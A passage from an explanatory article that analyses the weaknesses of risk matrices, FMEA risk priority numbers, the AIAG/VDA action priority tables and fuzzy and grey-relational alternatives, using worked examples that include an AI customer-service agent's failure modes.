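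The designer could fix this by adding higher frequency categories or by rating the total loss per week. Whether the original order is wrong also depends on how harm increases with leak size. The small leaks are worse if the damage is proportional to the fuel lost, but the matrix may be right if an ounce evaporates harmlessly and ten pounds can catch fire.

### More factors, same problem

Rating systems with more than two factors have the same weakness. *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems* (Cox, Babayev and Huber, 2005) examines systems that rate the risks of giving antimicrobial drugs to animals as "high", "medium" or "low". *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) adapts one of that paper's examples to biological weapons.

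Suppose three factors, such as how easily attackers can obtain an agent and how easily it spreads, each have a true value from 1 to 6. Values of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. Agent A has the values 3, 3 and 6, so its ratings are medium, medium and high. Agent B has 4, 4 and 4, so it is medium on everything. Going by the ratings, A is clearly worse. If the true risk is the sum of the values, the two agents are equal at 12. If it is the product, B is worse, with 64 against 54. (Rozell gives 36 for A, but the order is the same.)

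Values of 3 and 4 are both rated "medium", so the rating doesn't show the difference between them. Here, two such hidden differences outweigh the one visible step, from medium to high, if the true risk is the product of the values. Rozell reports that every order-preserving rating system has such inconsistencies unless each category stands for exactly one value.

### Why ratings cannot set a budget

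Cox also argued that the categories in a matrix cannot guide efficient spending. Suppose a company has £100,000 to spend. One red hazard costs it £100,000 a year on average, and the only available remedy costs £100,000 and would cut that loss by 30%, saving £30,000 a year. Two yellow hazards cost it £40,000 a year each, and a £50,000 remedy for each would cut the loss by 90%, saving £72,000 a year in total. If the company treated the red hazard first, it would forgo more than half of the possible saving.

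The company needs to know what each remedy costs and how much risk it removes, so neither accurate ratings nor a list of exact quantitative risks would solve this problem. Wall likewise argues that the best option is the one that reduces risk most within the budget.

The company also needs to know whether its remedies overlap and whether its hazards share causes. If outages cost £50,000 a year and each of two backup systems would prevent 80% of them, the first system saves £40,000. The second saves another £8,000 if it works independently, but nothing if it fails in the same circumstances as the first. Similarly, two red hazards with a shared cause may need only one remedy. A matrix doesn't show these connections because it rates each hazard separately.

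### Replies to Cox

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, replied to Cox's criticisms one by one. He accepts most of the findings but considers the consequence table in Cox's paper a poor example. He also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices separately from the information people put into them. He compares this to measuring a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which shows little about how people use the drug.

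Better design can solve some of the problems, such as the unclear categories behind the fuel-leak ratings. But it cannot make an equal-risk line follow the edges of a rectangle, so some reversals near the borders will remain. The mistakes Talbot's critics point out are not rare, either. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, summarizes a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of matrices in the oil and gas literature. Most of the papers they examined coloured the cells inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones. Cox's own recommendation was only to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

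The assumption that hazards are spread evenly over the square is harder to defend, because real hazards cluster in patterns nobody knows in advance. The 16%, 54% and 76% figures all depend on this assumption, so they are illustrations, not estimates of how matrices perform in practice. Even the two-by-two grid could do very well if severe hazards were also the most likely ones. If every hazard lay on the line where probability equals loss, the grid would never rank a pair in the wrong order. The lemmas hold however hazards are distributed, because they concern what a cell could contain. The "worse than useless" example shows that a matrix can fail this badly, but not how often it does.

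Glen Alleman, an engineer commenting on the blog Eight to Late, objected that Cox treats risk as something that changes smoothly, whereas some systems either work or fail disastrously. In crewed spaceflight and nuclear safety, he added, engineers describe each level of consequence in specific operational terms and do not multiply anything. The blog's author agreed that Cox's conclusions do not apply when the possible risks are separate points. A designer who knows those points can draw the borders between them and avoid every reversal. But anyone who knows the probabilities and losses that precisely can rank the hazards by quantitative risk, and Pickering and Cowley observe that a matrix is then unnecessary.

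The most fundamental reply is that expected loss is not the only reasonable measure of risk. A certain loss of £1,000 a year and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing £1 million have the same expected loss, but only the second could bankrupt a small firm. Wall argues that probability and outcome leave out the decision maker's preferences. In one of his examples, a simulation estimates the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years, and a payoff function gives losses more weight than gains. If the decision maker regards any cost above 20 units as a loss, the expected payoff is −8.4 and the risk deserves attention. If that threshold is above about 27.8 units, the expected payoff is positive and the same earthquakes pose no significant risk.

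Much of the proof also works with other measures of risk. Suppose a firm counts a loss of £1 million as 10,000 times as bad as a loss of £1,000, instead of 1,000 times. Its equal-risk lines have a different shape, but they still slope downwards, so a red cell still cannot share an edge with a green one. That holds for any measure that increases smoothly with both probability and loss. The second lemma also requires risk to shrink towards zero along the bottom row and left column. That may not happen if the lowest categories start above zero, as they do on logarithmic axes.

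Neither lemma applies to a board that refuses to accept any chance of bankruptcy, however small. For that board, risk jumps as soon as a loss becomes large enough to ruin the company, and it does not shrink towards zero as the probability does. The board could consistently colour the entire "catastrophic" column red, including the bottom cell, and put green cells right beside it, but it would then have to treat a meteorite strike on its only factory as a red risk.

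## What counting shows about the risk priority number

An RPN is the product of three scores from 1 to 10, so a spreadsheet can calculate it for all 1,000 possible combinations. In 2003 the reliability specialist John Bowles pointed out that the scale has gaps, shared values and uneven jumps, which the 2006 edition of IEC 60812 also describes. He added that comparing two RPNs generally requires knowing what the harms cost. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes his critique in detail. In the journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles also objected to treating ordinal ranks as quantities.

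### 1,000 combinations, 120 values

The 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives 17 as an example of a number that cannot be an RPN. Because 17 is prime and larger than 10, no three scores multiply to it. No multiple of 11, such as 990, can be an RPN either, because 11 is also a prime larger than 10. The six largest RPNs are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720.

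*A new method for failure modes and effects analysis* (Xie, 2013) gives the number of different values in each fifth of the scale. The last column of the table adds the number of combinations that produce those values.

| RPN | Different values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 67 | 710 |
| 201 to 400 | 26 | 188 |
| 401 to 600 | 17 | 70 |
| 601 to 800 | 7 | 25 |
| 801 to 1,000 | 3 | 7 |

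Half of the 1,000 combinations score 105 or less, and only 60 score above 500. A manager who takes 500 as the middle of the scale will therefore misread almost every number on a worksheet. Wheeler points out that 360 seems modest but exceeds the RPNs of 862 combinations.

The gaps mislead people who compare the sizes of RPNs, but they don't rank any failures in the wrong order. Taking the logarithm of every RPN would shrink the gaps at the top without changing the ranking. Adding the three scores would remove the gaps. However, *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) shows that up to 75 combinations would then share the same total.

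The more serious problem is that different combinations of ratings can produce the same RPN. The RPNs 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 combinations. The misdirected customer record in the earlier example scored 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. A failure that kills people, happens rarely and is fairly easy to catch could score 10 × 3 × 4 = 120, and so could a trivial one that nobody can catch, at 2 × 6 × 10. Only six RPNs (1, 125, 343, 512, 729 and 1,000) come from a single combination.

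Wheeler worked through the 15 combinations that give 360, using the car industry's scoring criteria. One describes a dangerous failure that occurs without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design. Another describes a flaw in fit and finish that affects just as many vehicles and cannot be caught during design. A coarser scale doesn't help. One of Wheeler's clients used only the scores 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 combinations still gave only 16 values.

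The risk priority number is the product of three ten-point judgements, so it appears to lie on a thousand-point scale. Franceschini and Galetto (2001) call this a fictitious increase in resolution in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*.

These counts give every combination equal weight, but in real worksheets some combinations are more common than others. Jim Venes, commenting on Wheeler's article as a reader, says that teams avoid very high and very low scores. The counts therefore describe the scale, and finding out how often teams run into a bad tie would require a study of completed worksheets.

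### One extra point can add 4 or 100

Raising one score by a point adds the product of the other two to the RPN. If severity and detection are both 10, an extra point of occurrence adds 100, but if both are 2, it adds only 4. Bowles compared two failures that each had an RPN of 192. The first scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, so one more point of severity raises its RPN to 256. The second scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, so the same change raises its RPN only to 216.

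Uneven effects can be legitimate. In quantitative risk, an extra 1% chance of losing £1 million matters more than an extra 1% chance of losing £100. But scoring points, unlike percentage points, vary in size. On the occurrence scale that Xie reproduces, going from 4 to 5 makes failures five times as common, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400, and raises the RPN by 25%. Going from 1 to 2 makes them about ten times as common and doubles the RPN.

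### Changing the labels changes the ranking

Relabelling ordinal categories without changing their order can reverse the ranking of two RPNs, though it should not. Franceschini and Galetto reproduce a worksheet for a cooling fan in which a motor fitted at the wrong angle scores 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 and a vibrating fan scores 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Suppose the company keeps its judgements of both failures but labels the fourth detection category 5 instead of 4 and raises every higher label by one. The vibrating fan now scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and goes to the top of the list.

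Wheeler argues that even if the steps on a well-designed scale are roughly equal, making it an interval scale, this justifies adding and subtracting ratings but not multiplying them, which also requires a true zero. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. RPNs have the same problem, because the ratios between them change if the categories are numbered from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10.

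| Failure | Scores from 1 to 10 | RPN | Same categories from 0 to 9 | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but rare | 10, 2, 6 | 120 | 9, 1, 5 | 45 |
| Moderate and more frequent | 5, 5, 4 | 100 | 4, 4, 3 | 48 |

Wheeler goes a little too far in calling the RPN "nonsense squared" and telling people who have used it successfully that their success came from something else. If one failure scores at least as high as another on all three scales, it will never rank lower, whatever positive labels the company chooses. About a third of pairs drawn at random from the 1,000 combinations of scores meet this condition. In the other two-thirds, each failure is worse than the other on at least one scale, and the choice of labels can put either one first.

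Wheeler's alternative is to write the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Sorting the codes ranks failures by severity and uses the other scores only to break ties. Relabelling the scores can't change this order, because the method does no arithmetic with them. The drawback is that even a small difference in severity outweighs any difference in the other two scores. Another reader, John Hartwell, asked whether 811 is really worse than 799. The first failure is slightly more severe, but it almost never happens and is almost certain to be caught, while the second is common and very hard to catch.

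### Comparing the RPN with expected cost

Some scales attach real quantities to their scores, so the RPN can be checked against those quantities. In *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, Kmenta and Ishii replaced the scores with a probability and a cost, and argued that multiplying ranks had produced inconsistent priorities. Their analysis follows whole chains of events instead of single failure modes. In one example that Xie reproduces, an oil leak may trigger a warning light that the driver notices, a light that the driver misses, or no light at all. The driver stops in the first case and ruins the engine in the other two. A standard worksheet would record only the ruined engine. Each chain has its own expected cost, which is its risk expressed in money.

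According to Xie, Kmenta and Ishii held detection constant when they compared the two methods. Xie questions that assumption, but it makes the problem easier to see. The following example has two failures, each with a detection score of 5, an occurrence rate from Xie's table and an invented cost.

| Failure | S | O | RPN | Rate | Cost of one failure | Expected cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
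| Poor performance that needs a repair | 7 | 3 | 105 | 1 in 15,000 | £2,000 | £0.13 |
| Sudden hazard that injures someone | 10 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 150,000 | £1,000,000 | £6.67 |

The repair ranks above the injury, although the injury's expected cost is 50 times as high. This ranking would be correct only if the injury cost less than ten times as much as the repair.

Choosing different costs can fix this pair but not the whole scale. Failures with severities of 10 and 5 and the same detection score have the same RPN whenever the milder one has twice the occurrence score. For equal RPNs to mean equal expected costs, the ratio of the two failures' costs must offset the ratio of their frequencies, which varies from one such pair of occurrence scores to another.

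| Tied severity and occurrence scores | Occurrence rates | How many times more the severe failure must cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 2 and 5 × 4 | 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 75 |
| 10 × 3 and 5 × 6 | 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 80 | 188 |
| 10 × 4 and 5 × 8 | 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 8 | 250 |

No single pair of costs satisfies all three rows because the occurrence scale is roughly logarithmic. Each point multiplies the failure rate, often by five or ten, but a score of 4 counts only twice as much as a score of 2 in the RPN. If all three scales were properly logarithmic, adding the scores would be correct. Ciani and colleagues report that the 2018 edition of IEC 60812 includes a version of the RPN that adds scores on logarithmic scales.

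Expected cost is hard to estimate, because somebody has to put a price on an injury and a new product has no failure history. William Levinson, a reader who suggested a similar calculation in response to Wheeler, admitted that exact figures are far easier to obtain in theory than in practice. The comparison also assumes that expected cost is the right measure, which a firm facing bankruptcy might dispute. But a company that rejects expected cost still needs a reason to rank its failures by RPN, and the tables above suggest there isn't a consistent one.

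### The problem with the detection score

Krisper's objection that a better detection score lowers the RPN without reducing the hazard itself is only partly right. The chance of catching a fault belongs in an estimate of risk, because nobody gets hurt if an inspector finds a cracked brake disc before the car leaves the factory. But it belongs there as a probability, and only if somebody finds the fault in time and acts on it.

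A low detection score can hide a deadly failure. Suppose severity and occurrence are both 10, the worst possible, but an inspection is almost certain to catch the fault, so detection scores 1. The RPN is 10 × 10 × 1 = 100, which is below the threshold of 125 in ASQ's example, so the company need not act. The RPN does not show that safety now depends entirely on the inspection. The same is true of the customer-service agent's filter, which cut the RPN for dangerous medical advice from 90 to 36. If an engineer switches the filter off during an update, customers are no longer protected, but the worksheet still shows 36.

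*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used RPNs to compare three ways of checking a patient's proton radiotherapy. Its scales, which come from an American medical physics group, give a frequency for each occurrence score and a chance of going undetected for each detection score, so readers can check the detection scores against percentages. Two failures of severity 10 show what can go wrong.

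| Scores (S, O, D) | RPN | How often it occurs | Chance it goes undetected | Undetected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 2 | 180 | 2% to 5% | 0.2% | 40 to 100 |
| 10, 5, 4 | 200 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1% | 10 to 20 |

The second failure has the higher RPN, but the first reaches patients at least twice as often, and about five times as often if both frequencies are at the top of their ranges. Both have the same severity, so the order is wrong however harm is valued.

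The same percentages show why a percentage fall in the RPN need not mean the same percentage fall in risk. Improving the detection score from 10 to 5 halves the RPN but makes missing a failure at least 10 times less likely, cutting the chance from over 20% to 2%. Improving it from 2 to 1 also halves the RPN but makes a miss 20 times less likely. Reducing the occurrence score from 2 to 1 halves both the RPN and the failure rate. Emert and colleagues found that checks based on machine log files cut the total RPN by 40.3%, compared with 34.7% for physical measurements and 8.5% for an independent dose calculation. They warn that these figures are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk. They knew their scales were strongly non-linear but kept the usual multiplication for continuity with existing practice.

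The scope of the detection score is also unclear. Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, divides it into control, which stops a failure from arising, and containment, which stops it from reaching the customer. One reader objected that control makes failures rarer, so it should already have lowered the occurrence score. A team that lowers both scores for the same control counts its benefit twice. Flaig also notes that the three scores are not independent. A deep scratch is easier to spot than a faint one, and a team's estimate of how often something fails depends on how many failures it catches. If the company reviews only a small sample of its agent's chats, it may record little bad advice and so give occurrence a low score.

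Flaig's remedy is to multiply the cost of a failure by its probability and divide by 11 minus the detection score. The cost and probability are real quantities, but the divisor is still an ordinal label. The best possible inspection can reduce the result only tenfold compared with the worst, but on the radiotherapy scale it makes a miss more than 2,000 times less likely. A more consistent approach is to use the probability of a miss directly, as Xie does, or to count the cost of finding a fault late. According to Xie, Rhee and Ishii's *Life Cost-Based FMEA Incorporating Data Uncertainty* counts that cost by estimating the time needed to detect and fix each failure.

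### Does the RPN only start a discussion?

Defenders of the RPN often reply that nobody should follow it blindly. Levinson calls it an aid to engineering judgement and says a failure that threatens life needs attention however low its other scores are. Christopher Vallee, another of Wheeler's readers, uses RPNs to assign resources and track changes, but looks at the three scores behind each number. Even Wheeler, who never uses FMEA, thinks doing one before production is better than doing nothing, because it can reveal something the designers overlooked. Ciani and colleagues found that every alternative formula they compared has problems of its own, and concluded that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many cases.

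This reply works when the team discusses every line of the worksheet, can see all three scores and is free to change the order. A bad tie then does little damage, because somebody will notice that one of the two failures can kill people. The reply works less well when the worksheet has hundreds of lines and the team has time for 20. The nuclear waste analysis describes the RPN as a measure of priority, not risk, but advises working on a failure with an RPN of 900 before one with an RPN of 30. PTC's *RPNs*, a manual page for FMEA software, tells users to sort the list from highest to lowest so that the top failures get immediate attention. Under either approach, the RPN determines what the team discusses first, and the team may never reach a failure near the bottom.

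A fixed cut-off leaves even less room for judgement. ASQ's threshold requires action only for scores above 125, which excludes 31 of the 100 combinations with severity 10 but includes 13 of the 100 with severity 2. A cut-off also gives teams a reason to lower a score by a point.

Some companies add a separate rule for severity. Franceschini and Galetto describe a policy of analysing every failure with a severity above 9 as well as every failure with an RPN above 500. Tom Hopper, a product developer whose customers insist on RPNs, sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the RPN only within each class. This stops a cosmetic flaw from outranking a lethal one, but the RPN can still misorder failures within a class. It would do so with the two radiotherapy failures above, which would both be in Hopper's top class.

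## Action priority tables in automotive FMEA

Hopper's method of sorting failures by severity before looking at the RPN is one company's private rule. The American and German car industries adopted a common rule with a similar aim in 2019, when AIAG and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook. It replaced the RPN with an action priority (AP), a rating of high, medium or low that a team reads from a table.

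### Why AIAG and the VDA dropped the RPN

The project began as an attempt to spare suppliers duplicate work, because a company that sold parts to both American and German carmakers had to score the same failures on two different sets of tables. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC), mentions the confusion this caused. Jochen Pfeufer, who led the project for the German side, writes in *New global FMEA standard* (2018) that the two bodies first made contact in November 2014 and mainly wanted to standardize the scoring criteria. They then took the opportunity to align the rest of their manuals, and by early 2016 they had agreed to drop the RPN from design FMEA.

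AIAG objected that the RPN gives the three scores equal weight. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a set of slides by AIAG's director for quality, illustrates this with an RPN of 80. Twenty-one combinations of scores multiply to 80. One is a life-threatening failure that happens often but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 1), and another is a common failure with no noticeable effect (1 × 8 × 10). The AP table rates 3 of the 21 combinations high, 5 medium and 13 low.

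### Reading the table

The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. It finds the rows for the severity score, narrows them down by occurrence score and then reads across to the detection score. The following table combines the excerpts printed in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022).

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
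|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | high | high | high | high |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | medium | high | high | high |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | low | low | medium | high |
| 7–8 | 8–10 | high | high | high | high |
| 7–8 | 6–7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 7–8 | 4–5 | medium | medium | medium | high |
| 7–8 | 2–3 | low | low | medium | medium |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | medium | medium | high | high |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | low | medium | medium | medium |
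| 4–6 | 4–5 | low | low | low | medium |
| 2–3 | 8–10 | low | low | medium | medium |

Every other combination is low, including all those with a severity or occurrence of 1. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, prints a version that differs in one cell, rating a severity of 7–8, an occurrence of 6–7 and a detection of 1 as high instead of medium. This changes only 4 of the 1,000 combinations.

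If the rating is high, the team must either find a way to improve prevention or detection, or document why the current controls are adequate. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other. If it is low, the team may act or record that no further action is required. AIAG and the VDA also recommend that management review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a high or medium rating. A team can therefore leave a high-rated failure as it is if it writes down the reason, whereas ASQ's tablet packager had to keep working until every RPN was below the threshold.

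Pfeufer's slides state that AP "is not the prioritization of High, Medium, or Low risk" but of the need for action. The table blurs this distinction because it uses the same three scores as the RPN and no information about what remedies could achieve or what they would cost. Without that information, it cannot solve the budgeting problem that Cox described. In practice, the warning mainly stops people from treating "low" as a claim that a failure is safe.

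The handbook has a separate table for systems that monitor themselves while the car is on the road. This table replaces occurrence with the frequency of the fault in use, and detection with a monitoring score. In the 2018 draft, a monitoring score of 10 meant that neither the car nor the driver could detect the fault in time to respond. Separating factory checks from monitoring on the road makes it less ambiguous when detection has to happen.

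### The same failures under both methods

The next table applies both methods to six failures. The first three come from earlier examples, the fourth from Barsalou and the fifth from Panyukov and colleagues.

| Failure | S, O, D | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent gives dangerous medical advice | 9, 2, 5 | 90 | medium |
| AI agent sends a record to the wrong person | 6, 5, 4 | 120 | low |
| Deadly, constant, almost certain to be caught | 10, 10, 1 | 100 | high |
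| Severe, rare, hard to catch | 9, 3, 7 | 189 | high |
| Minor, common, impossible to catch | 3, 7, 10 | 210 | low |
| Deadly, rare, fairly easy to catch | 10, 2, 4 | 80 | low |

The medical advice is severe but rare, so its RPN is lower than the misdirected record's and falls below ASQ's threshold. AP reverses that order, as well as the order of the fourth and fifth failures. It also flags the third, where safety depends entirely on one inspection.

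Panyukov and colleagues object to ratings like the third one. In the handbook, a detection score of 1 can mean that the design has already ruled the failure out, and they see no sense in reporting such a failure to management. But a failure ruled out by design should not have an occurrence score of 10, so the rating at least exposes a contradiction in the team's scores. For manufacturing processes, a 1 can also mean that a proven inspection always catches the failure. Management has good reason to know about that case, because people could die if the inspection stopped.

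Despite this protection, a deadly failure can still get a low priority, as the last row shows, if the team believes that it is rare and that existing checks will probably catch it. The priority for the medical advice also drops from medium to low once the company installs its filter, but like the RPN of 36, that rating is valid only while the filter is on.

### All the combinations

Applying the table to all 1,000 combinations gives the shares below. Panyukov and colleagues calculated most of the limits of the RPN ranges. The last column comes from Barsalou, who simulated 10,000 sets of scores in which every score from 1 to 10 was equally common.

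| AP | Share of combinations | Range of RPNs | Simulated sets with an RPN of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31.8% | 54 to 1,000 | 92.2% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 28 to 420 | 75.4% |
| Low | 46.8% | 1 to 210 | 13.2% |

The RPN ranges for high, medium and low action priority overlap so much that an RPN between 54 and 210 may go with any of the three. Barsalou gives three examples with an RPN of 100. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 5 and 2 give a high priority; 2, 10 and 5 give a medium priority; and 5, 2 and 10 give a low priority.

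Barsalou wanted to know whether AP would save work. An RPN cut-off of 100 required action on 5,141 of the 10,000 simulated failures, while AP rated 5,275 high or medium, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, AP added 759 failures with RPNs below 100 and left out 625 with RPNs of 100 or more.

Acting only on high ratings would reduce the list to 3,199 failures. Barsalou presents this as a possible saving, but any stricter rule shortens the list. Only 290 of the 1,000 combinations have an RPN above 200, so a company could save slightly more work by keeping the RPN and raising its cut-off to 200. The better argument for AP is that the failures left on the list are more severe.

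Barsalou notes that the shares will differ in practice. A company whose failures tend to be severe and frequent will have more high ratings, while one with mild failures and strong prevention will have more low ones.

### What the table improves

AP does not multiply the scores, so it does not have to treat them as if they were quantities. If a company renumbered its categories and changed the table headings to match, every failure would keep its rating. With the RPN, renumbering can change a failure's rating, as the cooling fan example showed.

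The table also gives severity the most influence. Panyukov and colleagues tried to measure this by counting a high rating as 9, a medium as 3 and a low as 1, which repeats the mistake of calculating with ordinal labels. Counting the high cells gives the same order of influence. Their full grid has 100 cells, 22 of them high. From the top band to the bottom one, the number of high cells falls from 12 to 0 for severity, from 10 to 0 for occurrence and only from 8 to 3 for detection.

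If a failure has a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 6, better inspection alone can lower the RPN but not the AP rating. The team must make the failure rarer, redesign the product so that the failure does less harm, or justify in writing why it relies on inspection.

### What the table leaves unsolved

The scores are as subjective as before. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, criticize FMEA for relying on arbitrary scoring tables and for ignoring how much team members disagree. AP does not address either complaint. When severity is 9 and detection is 4, an occurrence score of 3 gives a low rating and a score of 4 gives a high one. If half the team chooses 3 and the other half chooses 4, the worksheet shows only the score they settled on.

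The scoring criteria can also conflate frequency with uncertainty about frequency. In the 2018 draft, a design failure scored 10 for occurrence if it was extremely frequent or if nobody could yet tell how often it would happen. This treats new technology cautiously, because any such failure with a severity of 7 or more gets a high action priority. But a reader can't tell from the rating whether the team expects frequent failures or doesn't know how often they will occur.

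The jump from low to high in the example of the divided team also means that a low cell borders a high one, which Cox's first lemma forbids in a risk matrix. The same kind of error follows. In Pfeufer's draft criteria, a design failure with a severity of 10 endangers people, and one with a severity of 9 breaks a regulation. Consider two failures:

- A safety failure with scores of 10, 3 and 4 is low.
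- A regulatory failure with scores of 9, 4 and 2 is high.

Maisano and colleagues attribute to AIAG an occurrence scale on which a 3 means about 1 in 100,000 and a 4 means about 1 in 10,000. If the accident costs more than ten times as much as the breach, the low-rated failure has the higher expected cost, and its worse detection score widens the gap.

The borders between priority levels are a matter of judgement. A failure with scores of 6, 5 and 5 was high priority in the November 2018 draft but is low in the final table. The misdirected record would have been medium under the draft. AIAG and the VDA had received thousands of comments on the draft and had good reason to revise it, but a supplier's duty to act on a given failure depended on where the committee drew the lines. According to Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, each company should have its own AP table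 instead of sharing one. That would let a company match the table to its own products, but its suppliers would again have to work with several tables.

The three levels also group together very different failures. The repair and the injury whose costs the previous section compared are both medium, and the two radiotherapy failures are both high. If a third of a 300-line worksheet is rated high, the team has 100 failures to deal with and no order to follow. Sorting them by RPN would bring back the RPN's flaws, but sorting by Wheeler's three-digit code would at least put the most severe first.

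Panyukov and colleagues also object that low ratings far outnumber the others, whereas most risk matrices are more balanced. This objection is weak, because a table meant to direct limited effort should give most failures a low priority. Their stronger objection is that the table sorts each ten-point scale into only four or five bands. Detection scores of 7 and 10 fall in the same band, so a team's debate over which to assign has no effect on the rating.

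### Adoption and results

The RPN remains an option alongside AP. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), the January 2021 revision of J1739, introduced the AP method and included material from the joint handbook, but according to Barsalou, it lets users choose either rating. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) records that SAE gave the standard "stabilized" status on 7 May 2026. SAE defines a stabilized document as one frozen at its last active revision, so J1739 will probably keep offering both options.

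AIAG planned a gradual change. In September 2019 Gray expected carmakers to accept the new method at first, then require it for selected products, and finally require it for all new FMEAs. Companies did not have to redo old FMEAs, and QZ's *Der neue FMEA Standard* (2020), a German trade article, confirms that they could keep existing worksheets in their original form even when updating them. A supplier may therefore use both RPNs and APs for as long as its older products stay in production.

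The joint project has also not fully achieved the hoped-for single set of rules for every customer. Ford took part, yet in May 2025 the parts maker Huf was still telling its own suppliers to follow Ford's separate FMEA handbook (Huf Group, *Transfer the Customer Specific Requirements to suppliers*, 2025). This doesn't show whether Ford prefers AP or the RPN, and one company's requirements are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

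No published study appears to show that AP reduces failures in the field. Barsalou's simulation measures how many failures a team would have to act on, not how many it would prevent. SAE wrote in an earlier edition of J1739 that FMEA "has proven itself useful", but that judgement covers the whole method and predates AP. If a company's warranty claims fell after it switched to AP, the fall would be hard to attribute to AP because the same edition of the handbook also introduced a new seven-step procedure and completely revised the scoring tables (AIAG, 2019).

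## Fuzzy, grey and multi-criteria replacements for the RPN

The car industry replaced the RPN with a table, but academic researchers have mostly tried to replace it with better arithmetic, in hundreds of papers. In *FMEA Using Uncertainty Theories and MCDM Methods* (2016), Liu reviewed the proposals that use multi-criteria decision-making, a family of methods for ranking options scored on several scales. In *Failure mode and effect analysis using multi-criteria decision making methods* (2019), Liu, Chen and colleagues found many more. In *Failure mode and effect analysis improvement* (2020), Huang, You and colleagues counted improvements of every kind. The newest of these reviews, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Integrated with Multi-Attribute Decision-Making Methods Under Uncertainty* by Aleksić, Tadić and colleagues (2025), has a narrower scope, so its lower count does not mean that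 interest has collapsed.

| Review | Period | Papers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 1992–2016 | 64 | Multi-criteria methods |
| Liu and colleagues | 1998–2018 | 169 | Multi-criteria methods |
| Huang and colleagues | 1998–2018 | 236 | Any improvement to FMEA |
| Aleksić and colleagues | 2015–2024 | 68 | Multi-criteria methods or a modified RPN, combined with a model of uncertainty |

Most of these papers rank a short list of failures, often taken from an earlier paper, with a new formula and compare the result with that of the RPN or another formula. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, for example, takes six things that can go wrong during general anaesthesia from an earlier article and ranks them again. A new paper needs only a new combination of methods for expressing uncertain scores, weighting the three factors and ranking the failures. Each step has a dozen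 or more methods to choose from, which helps to explain why these papers keep appearing.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy methods let a score belong partly to two categories, so a severity of 6 can be mostly "medium" and slightly "high". *Risk assessment of organ transplant operation* outlines the procedure. One example is the customer record sent to the wrong person, which has scores of 6, 5 and 4.

The analyst first draws a curve for each category that gives every score a membership grade in it from 0 to 1. Suppose "low" peaks at 1, "medium" at 5 and "high" at 9, and each grade falls in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring peaks. A severity of 6 is then 0.75 medium and 0.25 high, an occurrence of 5 is entirely medium, and a detection score of 4 is 0.75 medium and 0.25 low.

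Experts then write if-then rules, such as "if severity is high and the other two are medium, priority is high". Three scales with three categories each require 27 rules, four of which apply here. Each rule's strength is the lowest of its three grades.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium (0.75) | medium (1) | medium (0.75) | medium | 0.75 |
| medium (0.75) | medium (1) | low (0.25) | low | 0.25 |
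| high (0.25) | medium (1) | medium (0.75) | high | 0.25 |
| high (0.25) | medium (1) | low (0.25) | medium | 0.25 |

Finally, the analyst converts the priorities back into a number. One simple way is to assign low, medium and high the values 2, 5 and 8, then average them, weighting each by the strength of its strongest rule: (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8) ÷ 1.25 = 5.

The result changes gradually as scores change, whereas a one-point change can move a failure from low to high in the AP table. But the result depends on the curves, the rules and the conversion, which somebody has to choose. If the experts had made the third rule give a medium priority, the record would score 4.25 instead of 5. Ciani and colleagues point out that a complete set may need hundreds of rules, which no expert can realistically supply. They also see a contradiction in using such subjective rules in a method meant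 to reduce subjectivity.

### Grey relational analysis

Grey relational analysis measures how close each failure's scores are to a reference series, such as the harmless scores 1, 1, 1. The analyst finds the gap Δ between each score and its reference, then converts it into a coefficient:

coefficient = (Δmin + ζΔmax) ÷ (Δ + ζΔmax)

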